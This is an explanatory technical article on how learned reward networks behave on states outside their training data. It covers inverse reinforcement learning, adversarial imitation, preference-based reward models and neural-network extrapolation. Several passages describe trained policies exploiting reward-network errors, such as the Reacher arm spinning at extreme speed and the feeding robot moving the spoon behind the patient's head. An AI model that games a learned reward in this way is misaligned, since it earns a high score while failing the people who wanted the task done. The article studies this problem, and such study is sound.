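# How learned reward networks behave on states outside their training data

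## What is a reward network, and when is a state outside its data?

A reward network is a neural network trained on demonstrations or people's comparisons to score how good a state, an action or a piece of text is. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by collecting as much numerical reward as it can. Programmers can write the reward by hand for some tasks, such as giving one point for winning a game of chess, but nobody knows how to do this for others. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that earns the reward but isn't what anyone wanted. Developers can instead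 train a reward network on examples, but the examples are finite, and a program that trains on the network's scores will reach situations that the examples do not contain.

### States, actions, policies and return

A standard test task called Reacher shows the parts. A simulated arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. The *state* is the description of the situation at one moment. In the version that Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used, it consists of eleven numbers: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the position of the target, the speed at which each joint turns, and the offset between fingertip and target. The *action* is two more numbers, the torques at the joints. The reward for one step is

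$$r(s,a) = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

which comes closest to zero when the fingertip rests on the target and the motors do almost nothing.

A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state, and is now usually a second neural network. Running it produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, and the rewards along a trajectory add up to the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor of γ per step. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a reward of 1 at every step forever, which adds up to a return of 10 when γ = 0.9. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its expected return. Because the return is a sum, a small error in the reward can have a large effect on it if the policy can stay where the error is. For example, a mistaken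 bonus of 0.1 at every step also adds 10 to the return when γ = 0.99.

The formula above is Reacher's *true reward*, the score that a reward network is meant to reproduce. Experimenters like such tasks because they can hide the formula, train a network on data the formula generated, and then compare the two. Outside test settings, nobody has a formula for the true reward, which is why people train reward networks.

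### Three ways to train a reward network

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations and infers a reward that would explain them. Its maximum-entropy form goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who used it to model the routes that drivers choose. A later refinement of it was the most popular formulation when Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the method. The assumption is that the demonstrator follows a trajectory τ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward. Training then looks for the network weights θ that make the demonstrations *D* most probable:

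$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau \in D} \log p_\theta(\tau), \qquad p_\theta(\tau) \propto \exp \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} r_\theta(s,a).$$

This version leaves out discounting and assumes each action has one certain result. If outcomes are random, a trajectory's probability is also multiplied by the probabilities of its outcomes. Because probabilities must sum to one, making the demonstrations more probable makes other trajectories less probable. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) uses a neural network in place of the weighted sum of hand-picked features found in most earlier work. Each training step takes how often the expert visits each state, subtracts how often a policy trained on the current reward would visit it, and passes the difference back through the network. This raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the policy and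 lowers it where the expert goes less often.

Working out where the policy would go means solving a reinforcement learning problem inside every update, which is expensive. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced that step with a *discriminator*, a classifier *D*(*s*,*a*) that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the policy. Its objective is the ordinary one for a two-way classifier:

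$$\min_D \; -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ln D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\ln(1 - D(s,a))].$$

The policy then receives −ln(1 − *D*) as its reward, which increases as the classifier rates its behaviour as more expert-like. The two networks train in alternation. (The original paper labels expert and policy the other way round; Santana notes that most later code uses the labels given here.) Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use ln *D* − ln(1 − *D*) instead. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. They found the formula from Fu and colleagues best with machine-made demonstrations and −ln(1 − *D*) better with human ones.

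If a discriminator is used as a reward network and training succeeds completely, the policy and expert become indistinguishable, so *D* is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is 0.69 whatever the policy does. Fu and colleagues therefore judged the plain discriminator unsuitable as a reward to reuse in other settings. They defined their discriminator as exp(*f*) / (exp(*f*) + π(*a*|*s*)), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The learned function *f* then remains usable as a score even when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert.

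Both methods need someone who can demonstrate the task. *Pairwise comparisons* need only someone who can recognize good behaviour. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns scores into predicted choices, and training makes the actual choices as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau_B \succ \tau_A} \log \frac{\exp r_\theta(\tau_B)}{\exp r_\theta(\tau_A) + \exp r_\theta(\tau_B)},$$

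where *r*<sub>θ</sub>(τ) is the summed reward over the clip and the outer sum runs over all pairs in which the person chose τ<sub>B</sub>. Chess ratings work the same way: a difference in points corresponds to a probability of winning. If the network's total for one clip exceeds the other's by 2, the formula predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. Developers of language models commonly train on comparisons of this kind, and call the result a *reward model*.

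### Offline learning and the support

The two demonstration methods contain a partial safeguard. When the policy drifts into states the expert does not visit, the next update lowers the reward there. This works only while the policy can keep acting, in the world or in a simulator, and the reward network keeps learning from what the policy does. *Offline* learning removes the safeguard because the learner has a fixed dataset and gets no new interaction or feedback. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, study inverse reinforcement learning under that restriction. Their motivating examples are healthcare, driving and robotics, where records of human behaviour exist and trial and error is costly or dangerous. A related case is the *frozen* reward network, which does not change while a policy trains against it. In both cases, it matters a great deal which states the data covered.

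The *support* is the region of states and actions that the data cover, and everything else is off-support. In a problem with a few dozen discrete states, one can check coverage by counting how often each state and action occurs. Reacher has thirteen continuous inputs, so almost no state recurs exactly, and "covered" has to mean something looser than "present in the dataset".

Being outside the convex hull of the training data cannot by itself explain a network's errors, because in high dimensions nearly all new samples are outside it, and networks often predict well on them. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines *interpolation* as predicting inside the hull and *extrapolation* as predicting outside it. If the data are spread evenly over a cube, the share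 of the cube further than 5% of its width from every face is 81% in two dimensions, about 25% in thirteen, and less than 0.003% in a hundred. Almost all the space in high dimensions is therefore near the boundary, so a new sample nearly always falls outside the hull of the old ones, even when both come from the same source. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above roughly a hundred dimensions interpolation in this sense almost surely never happens.

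A point inside the convex hull of the training data may still not correspond to any possible state. Reacher's inputs include the cosine and sine of each joint angle, so a joint at 0 degrees gives (1, 0) and one at 180 degrees gives (−1, 0). The point halfway between them, (0, 0), is inside the hull but corresponds to no angle.

It seems better to treat "outside the data" as a matter of degree, which depends on how much training data lies near the state on the inputs that affect the score. Tien and colleagues give a clear example. For Reacher, they generated 324 trajectories by mixing an expert policy with random actions in varying proportions, and trained a reward network on all 52,326 pairs. The network ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but a policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast. The training data included folded arms, which the network correctly scored below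 a successful reach. Joint speed was also a familiar input, but the data had no speeds that high.

The study's other robot feeds a patient with a spoon. In the training trajectories, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. Such data often include a spoon a few centimetres from the mouth and a head in that position, but the arrangement of the two was new. Combinations like this are easy to miss because each input can fall within its training range when checked separately.

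Some inputs are unlike anything in the data by any measure. If a reward network was trained on camera images of one laboratory bench, a picture of a cluttered kitchen differs from them in nearly every respect the network could use. Inputs like this far outnumber those that resemble the data. Christiano and colleagues remark that in their high-dimensional tasks the intended behaviour occupies a low-dimensional surface within the space of states, and that the robot usually could not reach a state picked at random. This reduces the risk somewhat, because a policy can exploit the network's errors only in states it can reach.

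### The same idea for text

With a language model, the prompt serves as the state and the whole response serves as the action. The reward model outputs one number for the pair. All the cases above have counterparts. A response may be five times longer than any that people compared, it may use a familiar bulleted format for a subject that appeared only in plain prose in the training data, or it may be a string of random characters.

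Distance between two texts is hard to define, so research on language models usually uses distributions, which describe how probable each response is. People compare responses from one distribution, and training the policy creates another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the trained policy's responses. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound that includes both the reward model's error on its training data and a coverage coefficient for the mismatch between those data and the policy's output. More comparisons of the old kind can reduce the training error, but reducing the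 mismatch requires comparisons of responses closer to those the policy now writes.

### Why a policy leaves the support

A policy can leave the support of the data without anyone steering it there. The data come from some other policy, which may be a human demonstrator, an expert program with random actions mixed in, or an earlier version of the language model. A policy that acts differently visits different states. At the start of training, a robot's policy often has random weights, and its first trajectories will look nothing like an expert's. Even a good expert dataset is sparse. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves many state-action pairs unseen simply for lack of data.

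Mistakes also accumulate. Santana describes how this happens in policies that copy an expert's actions directly. A small mistake leads to a state that the expert never visited, the policy acts worse there, and the next state is even less like the ones the expert visited. If a policy has a 1% chance per step of making a mistake that takes it outside the data, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in a hundred steps.

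The drift described so far has no preferred direction, but training on a learned reward gives it one. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring behaviour more probable, and the usual objective does not account for how much data supports the score. If two actions are equally good but one leads to a region where the network's output is half a point too high, the policy will come to favour that action. *RENEW* (2026) describes the same problem in learned world models, which are networks that predict the next state. It says that a policy that plans with such a model finds and exploits the transitions on which the model is unreliable. In Reacher, Tien and colleagues traced the spinning to a slight correlation between joint speed and reward in the training data. The policy followed that correlation to speeds outside the data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. When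 reward networks trained only on early comparisons did badly, Christiano and colleagues likewise blamed a shift in the states that the policy visits.

A policy may have to do things its demonstrators did not in order to outperform them, so forbidding it to leave the support would not be a satisfactory solution in general. Robots also encounter new surroundings whatever their policy. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting robots, notes that standard reward learning assumes training and test trajectories come from the same distribution. On novel states, the learned reward may take arbitrary or misleading values. Yue and colleagues call the resulting failure *reward extrapolation error*. More narrowly, the extrapolation error at a state outside the support is the learned reward minus the true reward.

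A neural network returns a number for any input of the right size, and we can't tell from the number alone whether there were training data near that input. A policy that reaches states outside the training data therefore still receives a reward at every step. What values does the network output in those states, and what happens to the true reward when a policy acts on those values?

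## Why does fitting the data leave the reward elsewhere undetermined?

Training a reward network adjusts its outputs along the gradient of an objective. To test whether the data determine the reward at a state, one can change only that reward and check whether the objective changes. The simplest case is a reward table with a separate number for every state and action. Under all three training methods, the gradient for an entry is zero if its state and action occur neither in the data nor in any trajectory the policy produces during training. The entry then keeps its starting value, whatever the true reward is.

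### The gradient at a single state

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the log-probability of a demonstration τ is *r*(τ) − log *Z*. Here *r*(τ) is the demonstration's total reward, and *Z* is the sum of exp *r*(τ′) over all possible trajectories τ′, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Let *n*<sub>τ</sub>(*s*,*a*) be the number of times τ passes through state *s* with action *a*. The derivative of *r*(τ) with respect to the table entry *r*(*s*,*a*) is just this count. The derivative of log *Z* is

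$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial r(s,a)} = \sum_{\tau'} \frac{\exp r(\tau')}{Z}\, n_{\tau'}(s,a) = \mu_\pi(s,a).$$

The fraction is the model's probability for τ′, so the sum is the expected number of visits by the policy that the current reward implies. Averaging over all demonstrations gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(s,a)} = \mu_D(s,a) - \mu_\pi(s,a),$$

where μ<sub>D</sub> is the average number of visits in the demonstrations. Suppose the expert drives over a certain crossing in 90% of trajectories and the policy in 40%. The gradient there is +0.5. A shortcut that only the policy takes, in half its trajectories, gets −0.5, and a yard that neither of them enters gets 0. This is the difference that Wulfmeier and colleagues pass back through their network, and it is still in use: Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, train the cost map of an off-road vehicle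 with it. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.)

The maximum-entropy policy gives every possible trajectory some probability, so an exact calculation would put at least a tiny negative gradient on every reachable state that the expert avoids. Exact calculation is practical only in small problems. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) instead estimates the policy term from a limited number of trajectories, each weighted by exp *r*(τ) divided by the sampler's probability of producing it. If a state the expert avoids appears in none of these trajectories, its gradient is exactly zero.

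The discriminator behaves similarly. If *f* is its raw output, with *D* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>), then training moves *f*(*s*,*a*) in the direction

$$\rho_E(s,a)\,(1 - D) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\,D,$$

where ρ<sub>E</sub> and ρ<sub>π</sub> are the shares of expert and policy samples at that state and action. The two parts balance when *D* = ρ<sub>E</sub>/(ρ<sub>E</sub> + ρ<sub>π</sub>), the optimal discriminator in Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. Where both shares are zero, this is 0/0, and every value of *D* fits equally well. The same paper proves that if the discriminator's formula includes the policy's own probabilities, its gradient is equal to the maximum-entropy one.

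For pairwise comparisons, let *P* be the probability that the network gives to the choice a person actually made, clip *B* over clip *A*. The gradient of log *P* is

$$(1 - P)\,\big(n_B(s,a) - n_A(s,a)\big).$$

If *P* is already 88%, each visit to a state in the preferred clip pushes that state's reward up by 0.12, and each visit in the rejected clip pushes it down by 0.12. States that occur in neither clip, or equally often in both, get no push. The formula has no policy term, so the policy's behaviour affects the reward only if somebody collects comparisons of it.

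### How online training corrects itself

The policy term gives the two demonstration methods a partial safeguard against overrated states. When reinforcement learning draws the policy to an overrated state that the expert never visits, μ<sub>π</sub> rises while μ<sub>D</sub> stays at zero, so the gradient becomes more negative and the reward falls until the state no longer attracts the policy. The more strongly an error attracts the policy, the more strongly the update corrects it. *Guided Cost Learning* depends on this loop. Its policy steers new samples toward trajectories that the current cost function rates well, and the next cost update uses those samples.

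The correction doesn't reach states that the policy fails to find. Finn, Christiano and colleagues note this problem for the wider family of models that includes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. If the sampling procedure cannot find a region, the model may wrongly treat it as highly probable, which here means giving it a high reward. Similarly, in *Guided Cost Learning*, when each update used only a few samples, the objective often grew without bound unless the experimenters added demonstrations to the policy's samples. This is probably because, when no sample resembles the demonstrations, training can keep raising their reward without increasing the estimate of log *Z*.

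The policy term also pulls the reward toward the expert's habits, which need not match the true reward. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) trained networks on 25,000 driving demonstrations from Milton Keynes, England. All the learned maps showed extra obstacles starting about 13 metres ahead of the vehicle, where the demonstrations ended. Because the planner had explored beyond that distance, training lowered the reward there whether or not the ground was drivable.

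Offline learning loses even this imperfect correction, because a fixed dataset supplies no trajectories from the current policy. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) describes the same problem for value functions, which estimate future return. Online, the policy visits the state-action pairs it has misjudged and the new data correct the estimate, but offline the errors build up. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), online learning can be unsafe because it explores, and offline learning because it cannot verify its extrapolations. Some methods fall in between and reuse trajectories from earlier policies. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that this is more efficient but introduces a distribution-shift error, because the samples come from the states that earlier policies visited.

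One way to restore the policy term is to simulate the missing trajectories. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes methods that fit a model of the environment to the dataset, train a policy inside that model, and then update the reward. This helps only as far as the model is accurate outside the dataset, and the model is fitted to the same incomplete data. The method that the note sets out in detail therefore penalizes extrapolation beyond the data's support. The note also gives a guarantee on the reward error, but the proof assumes a linear structure and does not carry over directly to neural networks. According to Yue and colleagues, simply combining maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with an estimated model often works poorly in continuous, high-dimensional tasks, which was one motivation for their more conservative algorithm, CLARE.

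### Shared weights move the reward anyway

A neural network does not store a separate number for each state. All its outputs depend on the same weights θ, so a step that changes the reward at one state usually changes it at others. Let δ be the gradient with respect to the reward at *x*, for example the difference in visits above. By the chain rule, a training step with learning rate η moves the weights by ηδ∇<sub>θ</sub>*r*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*). If the step is small, the reward at another state *x*′ changes by approximately

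$$\Delta r(x') \approx \eta\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x).$$

The inner product on the right, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the two outputs depend on the same weights. For a table, it is 1 if *x* and *x*′ are the same state and 0 otherwise. For a straight line, *r*(*x*) = *wx* + *b*, the gradient at *x* is (*x*, 1), so the inner product is *xx*′ + 1. A step that raises the reward at −1 by 0.2 therefore also raises it at 0 by 0.1 and lowers it at 3 by 0.2.

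Adding up all the steps of training gives

$$r_{\text{final}}(x') \approx r_{\text{initial}}(x') + \eta \sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_t).$$

The initialization sets the starting value. The inner products depend on the architecture and the weights at each step, and the points *x*<sub>t</sub> and pushes δ<sub>t</sub> come from the data and any policy samples. If *x*′ is not among those points, the true reward at *x*′ does not appear in the sum. The learned reward at *x*′ may still be close to the true one, but only if the way the network generalizes happens to suit the task.

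Experiments on learned driving costs show all three influences. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) trained three architectures on the same demonstrations, each about 15 metres long. The networks predicted human paths about equally well, with average distances of 0.20 to 0.23 between predicted and driven paths on the paper's measure, but their cost maps differed visibly where the laser scanner returned few points. The researchers also invented trajectories that ended in collisions and set each network's threshold to reject all of them. At those thresholds, the networks also rejected 21%, 47% and 100% of the trajectories people had driven. Extrapolation does not explain the whole gap, because the worst network also discarded information about exact positions. Still, the thresholds depended on how the networks scored collisions, which never appeared in the demonstrations.

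Initialization also matters. In the later study with Rao, networks that started from random weights produced noisy areas and artificial obstacles. The researchers traced these to terrain that neither the demonstrations nor the planner had explored, where the network received no error signal and had to generalize from other terrain. They then trained a network to copy a hand-designed cost map before fitting it to the demonstrations. The typical distance between predicted and driven paths fell from 0.218 to 0.182, and the maps had fewer artifacts. The pretrained network also treated slopes as drivable and stairs as obstacles, whereas the hand-designed map could get both wrong.

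Even a network's random starting weights can affect the reward it learns. In theory, the maximum-entropy assumption should lead to a single solution for a given set of demonstrations. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks could converge to meaningfully different solutions, and they warn of confident mistakes on rarely visited terrain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) reports training a small reward network ten times in a simple navigation task. The estimates varied least at frequently visited states and most in the bottom left corner. The variation seems to have done little harm in that task, since a policy trained on the learned reward followed the same path as the optimal one.

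### A perfect fit that is wrong by six

A reward network can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong outside it, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the true reward is −|*x*|, which is highest at 0 and falls off equally on both sides. The training data cover only *x* from −2 to 0, where −|*x*| equals *x*. A network that learns *r*(*x*) = *x* therefore fits every training point exactly, as well as every held-out point from the same interval. But at *x* = 3 it outputs +3, while the true reward is −3, so the extrapolation error is +6.

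It does not help to collect more data between −2 and 0. Consider a reward with two adjustable weights,

$$r(x) = a \max(0, x) - b \max(0, -x).$$

With *b* = 1, the network fits the data perfectly for any value of *a*. If *a* = 1 the function is *x*, and if *a* = −1 it is −|*x*|. The gradient with respect to *a* is max(0, *x*), which is zero at every training point, so *a* keeps its initial value. A network that starts with *a* = 0.4 will output 1.2 at *x* = 3 however long it trains. Many training procedures also shrink unused weights toward zero, in which case the output at *x* = 3 becomes 0, still well above the true reward of −3. In larger networks, units that are active on both sides of zero tend to continue the trend in a straight line, so an output of +3 at *x* = 3 is quite realistic.

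A single comparison from outside the interval would expose the problem. If people had to choose between *x* = 3 and *x* = 0, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that 95% choose 3 under the learned reward, but that 95% choose 0 under the true reward. A policy that starts at −2 and moves right improves on both rewards until it reaches 0. Beyond that point the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, much as the feeding robot's learned reward kept rising behind the patient's head.

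### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In the example above, the network had the correct scores for its training points. Demonstrations contain no scores, so inverse reinforcement learning leaves the reward underdetermined even at states the expert visits often. The expert's policy is optimal under the reward the expert had in mind, but it is also optimal under a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Researchers call this *reward ambiguity*, and *BiCQL-ML* (2025) still lists it among the problems of the offline setting.

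The maximum-entropy assumption rules out some of these candidates. A reward of zero everywhere would predict random behaviour, which doesn't match a skilled demonstrator. But if all trajectories have the same length, adding 5 to the reward at every step multiplies every exp *r*(τ) by the same factor, so the trajectory probabilities don't change. It doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length either. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the length stays fixed, because the ranking of policies doesn't change.

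Limited coverage makes the ambiguity worse. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study the *feasible set*, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy achieves the highest possible return. They prove that an offline learner cannot recover this set when the data cover only part of the state-action space, even with unlimited samples from that part. For example, suppose an expert always turns left at a junction. Under one candidate reward, this earns a total of 5, while reaching a certain building earns 10. The candidate is not feasible if the right-hand road leads to the building, because the expert should have turned right, but it may be feasible if the road is a dead end. The data don't show where that road leads, because they contain no right turns. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets that the data can determine: the rewards that are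 feasible wherever the unseen roads lead, and the larger set of rewards that are feasible for at least one possibility.

If the only data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, every reward in the smaller set must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative, at every state the expert visits. The set therefore excludes a reward under which braking gives less immediate reward than not braking but leads to more reward later, even if that is why the driver brakes. According to Lazzati and colleagues, this brings the method closer to copying the expert's actions directly, with the same limitations. Knowing where one of the untried actions leads can be enough for the set to include a reward like the one in the braking example.

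These difficulties combine to produce *reward extrapolation error*, in which a learned reward fails to explain the task correctly and misguides the agent in unseen environments. Yue and colleagues attribute it to demonstrations that cover only some states and to flexible reward networks with many inputs. They say reward ambiguity and the lack of a true reward signal make the problem worse. The learned reward can be too high or too low, but *SR-Reward* (2025) emphasizes overestimates, which draw the policy away from the demonstrations.

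## What values do neural networks produce far from their data?

Two findings about networks outside their training data seem to conflict. One is that the output continues in a straight line and can grow without limit, so a reward network could give an extreme state an enormous score. The other is that the output settles near a constant, roughly the average of the training labels, so a reward network would give an unfamiliar state a mediocre score. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary regression networks and image classifiers, so applying it to rewards is partly inference.

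### Straight lines beyond the data

A *ReLU*, a common unit in neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear function in each. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so a point that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the network's output changes at a constant rate.

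This could in principle happen only very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that it happens quickly. Let *v* be a direction from the origin and *f* the trained network. For any step *h* > 0, as *t* grows,

$$\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v,$$

and the difference between the two sides shrinks at a rate of *O*(1/*t*). If the input is ten times as far out, the bound on the difference is a tenth as large. The slope β<sub>v</sub> depends on the training data and on the direction. The proof covers two-layer networks that learn by squared error in an idealized setting, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps.

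Ordinary finite networks behave in much the same way. Xu and colleagues trained them on quadratic functions, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values, with one, two or eight inputs. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they picked 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they recorded the output at about a hundred points, from the edge of the data to roughly ten times the data's range beyond it, and fitted a straight line. The fit's R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. Most networks' outputs therefore became linear almost immediately outside the data, even when the learned function was curved.

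A straight continuation is correct only if the true function is also straight. With suitable training settings, the networks extrapolated sums of absolute values correctly, because these are linear along every line outward from zero, but they failed on the other three functions. Reacher's true reward has both a linear and a nonlinear term. The distance between fingertip and target grows linearly with the offset between them, so a network could continue this term correctly, but the penalty for effort is quadratic. Suppose a network fits −*a*² for torques between −1 and 1 and continues beyond 1 with the slope it has there, −2. At a torque of 3 it outputs −5, while the true value is −9, so it understates the penalty for extreme effort.

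A network needs suitable training data to extrapolate even a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network converges to the true linear function everywhere if the support of the training data contains a connected set with a point in every direction from the origin, such as a cube around zero. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input had the same value in all training examples, or when some inputs took only positive or only negative values. They relate this to spurious correlations. For example, if every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, the data lacks some combinations of features.

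The network in the earlier example, which learned *r*(*x*) = *x* where the true reward was −|*x*|, had data on only one side of zero. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ReLU network extrapolates |*x*| with almost no error if its training interval contains the corner at zero. That network needed examples on both sides of the corner, but not far from it.

### Smooth and bounded activation functions

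The function that a unit applies to its input is called its *activation function*. Sigmoid and tanh units level off at both ends, so a network that adds up a finite number of them must level off too, but it is hard to predict where. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on *x*² between −3 and 3, where the function reaches 9 at both edges. Outside that range, the network's output kept rising and flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Because *x*² keeps growing while the output stays bounded, the error still becomes arbitrarily large.

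Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on sin(*x*) between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% of the function's typical size in that interval and 156% between π and 3π, where the output levelled off. The same architecture with sin(*x*) and cos(*x*) as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both intervals, because those inputs repeat every 2π and the training data cover all their values. Reacher represents its joint angles in the same way, so a turning arm cannot produce an angle input outside the usual range. Joint speeds enter as plain numbers and can go outside their usual range.

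Networks sometimes extrapolate better when their activation function matches the task. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well when the true function was also built from tanh and the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, since stacking quadratic units produces higher powers. These results are hard to use for rewards, because a designer who knew the shape of the true reward would have less need to learn it.

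Many current language models use GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU. A GELU outputs *x*Φ(*x*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. It grows linearly for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. One might therefore expect a GELU network to grow on one side and flatten on the other, but Rocha and colleagues show that it usually grows on both. Units with positive input weights grow to the right, and units with negative input weights grow to the left. For one unit of each sign,

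$$x\,\Phi(x) + (-x)\,\Phi(-x) = x\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(x/\sqrt{2}\right),$$

which is close to |*x*| for large *x* in either direction.

A single GELU unit flattens on one side, but the output of a whole network can keep growing on both sides of its training data because its units can have input weights of opposite signs. One network with 64 GELU units, 34 with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, was trained on *x*² between −3 and 3. It output about 1,100 at 200 and 1,180 at −200, where the true value is 40,000. Across several widths and random starts, the output grew on both sides in 14 of 15 networks. In the remaining one, every input weight ended up positive, so the output flattened on the left. All these networks had one input and one hidden layer, so the result does not establish that the score of a large language model grows without limit.

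### Confident classifiers

Linear growth also affects classifiers, even though they output probabilities between 0 and 1. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the probabilities depend on the differences between scores. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%. If the lead grows in proportion to distance, then at ten times the distance it is 10 and the probability is above 99.99%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes' scores have exactly the same slopes in any region.

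They tested this by multiplying images of random noise by an increasing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small colour photographs and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. But when they clipped the enlarged noise to the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this overconfidence by changing the architecture to include an extra class, whose score eventually dominates the others as the input moves away from the data.

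Discriminators are classifiers too, so the same growth can enter a reward. If *f* is the discriminator's raw output, the reward −ln(1 − *D*) equals ln(1 + e<sup>*f*</sup>). This is close to *f* when *f* is large and positive, and close to 0 when *f* is large and negative. The reward rises without limit wherever *f* does, even though *D* never exceeds 1. The alternative reward ln *D* − ln(1 − *D*) equals *f* exactly, so it can rise or fall without limit. These conclusions follow from the formulas. Hein and colleagues tested image classifiers and did not test rewards.

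### Drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite behaviour in networks with high-dimensional inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to approach what the researchers call the *optimal constant solution*:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i).$$

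This is the output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. With squared error, it is the average label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. A network that predicts a mean and a variance would output the overall mean and variance of the labels.

The study used eight datasets, including photographs of objects, animals, skin lesions and faces, as well as Amazon reviews. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer. The researchers used all three of these losses across the experiments. Some test inputs were artificially noisy or blurred, and others differed naturally from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs or reviews by different users. To measure how unusual a test set was, the researchers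 trained a separate classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the image or text model's predictions tended to be to the optimal constant.

Each layer of the network multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix *W* and adds a fixed bias *b*. Features from training inputs lie mostly in the few directions that *W* amplifies, whereas features from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so *W*φ is smaller. This effect becomes stronger in later layers, and the output depends increasingly on the biases, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues calculated what the biases alone would produce at a late layer and found it close to the optimal constant. They saw features shrink in networks for handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

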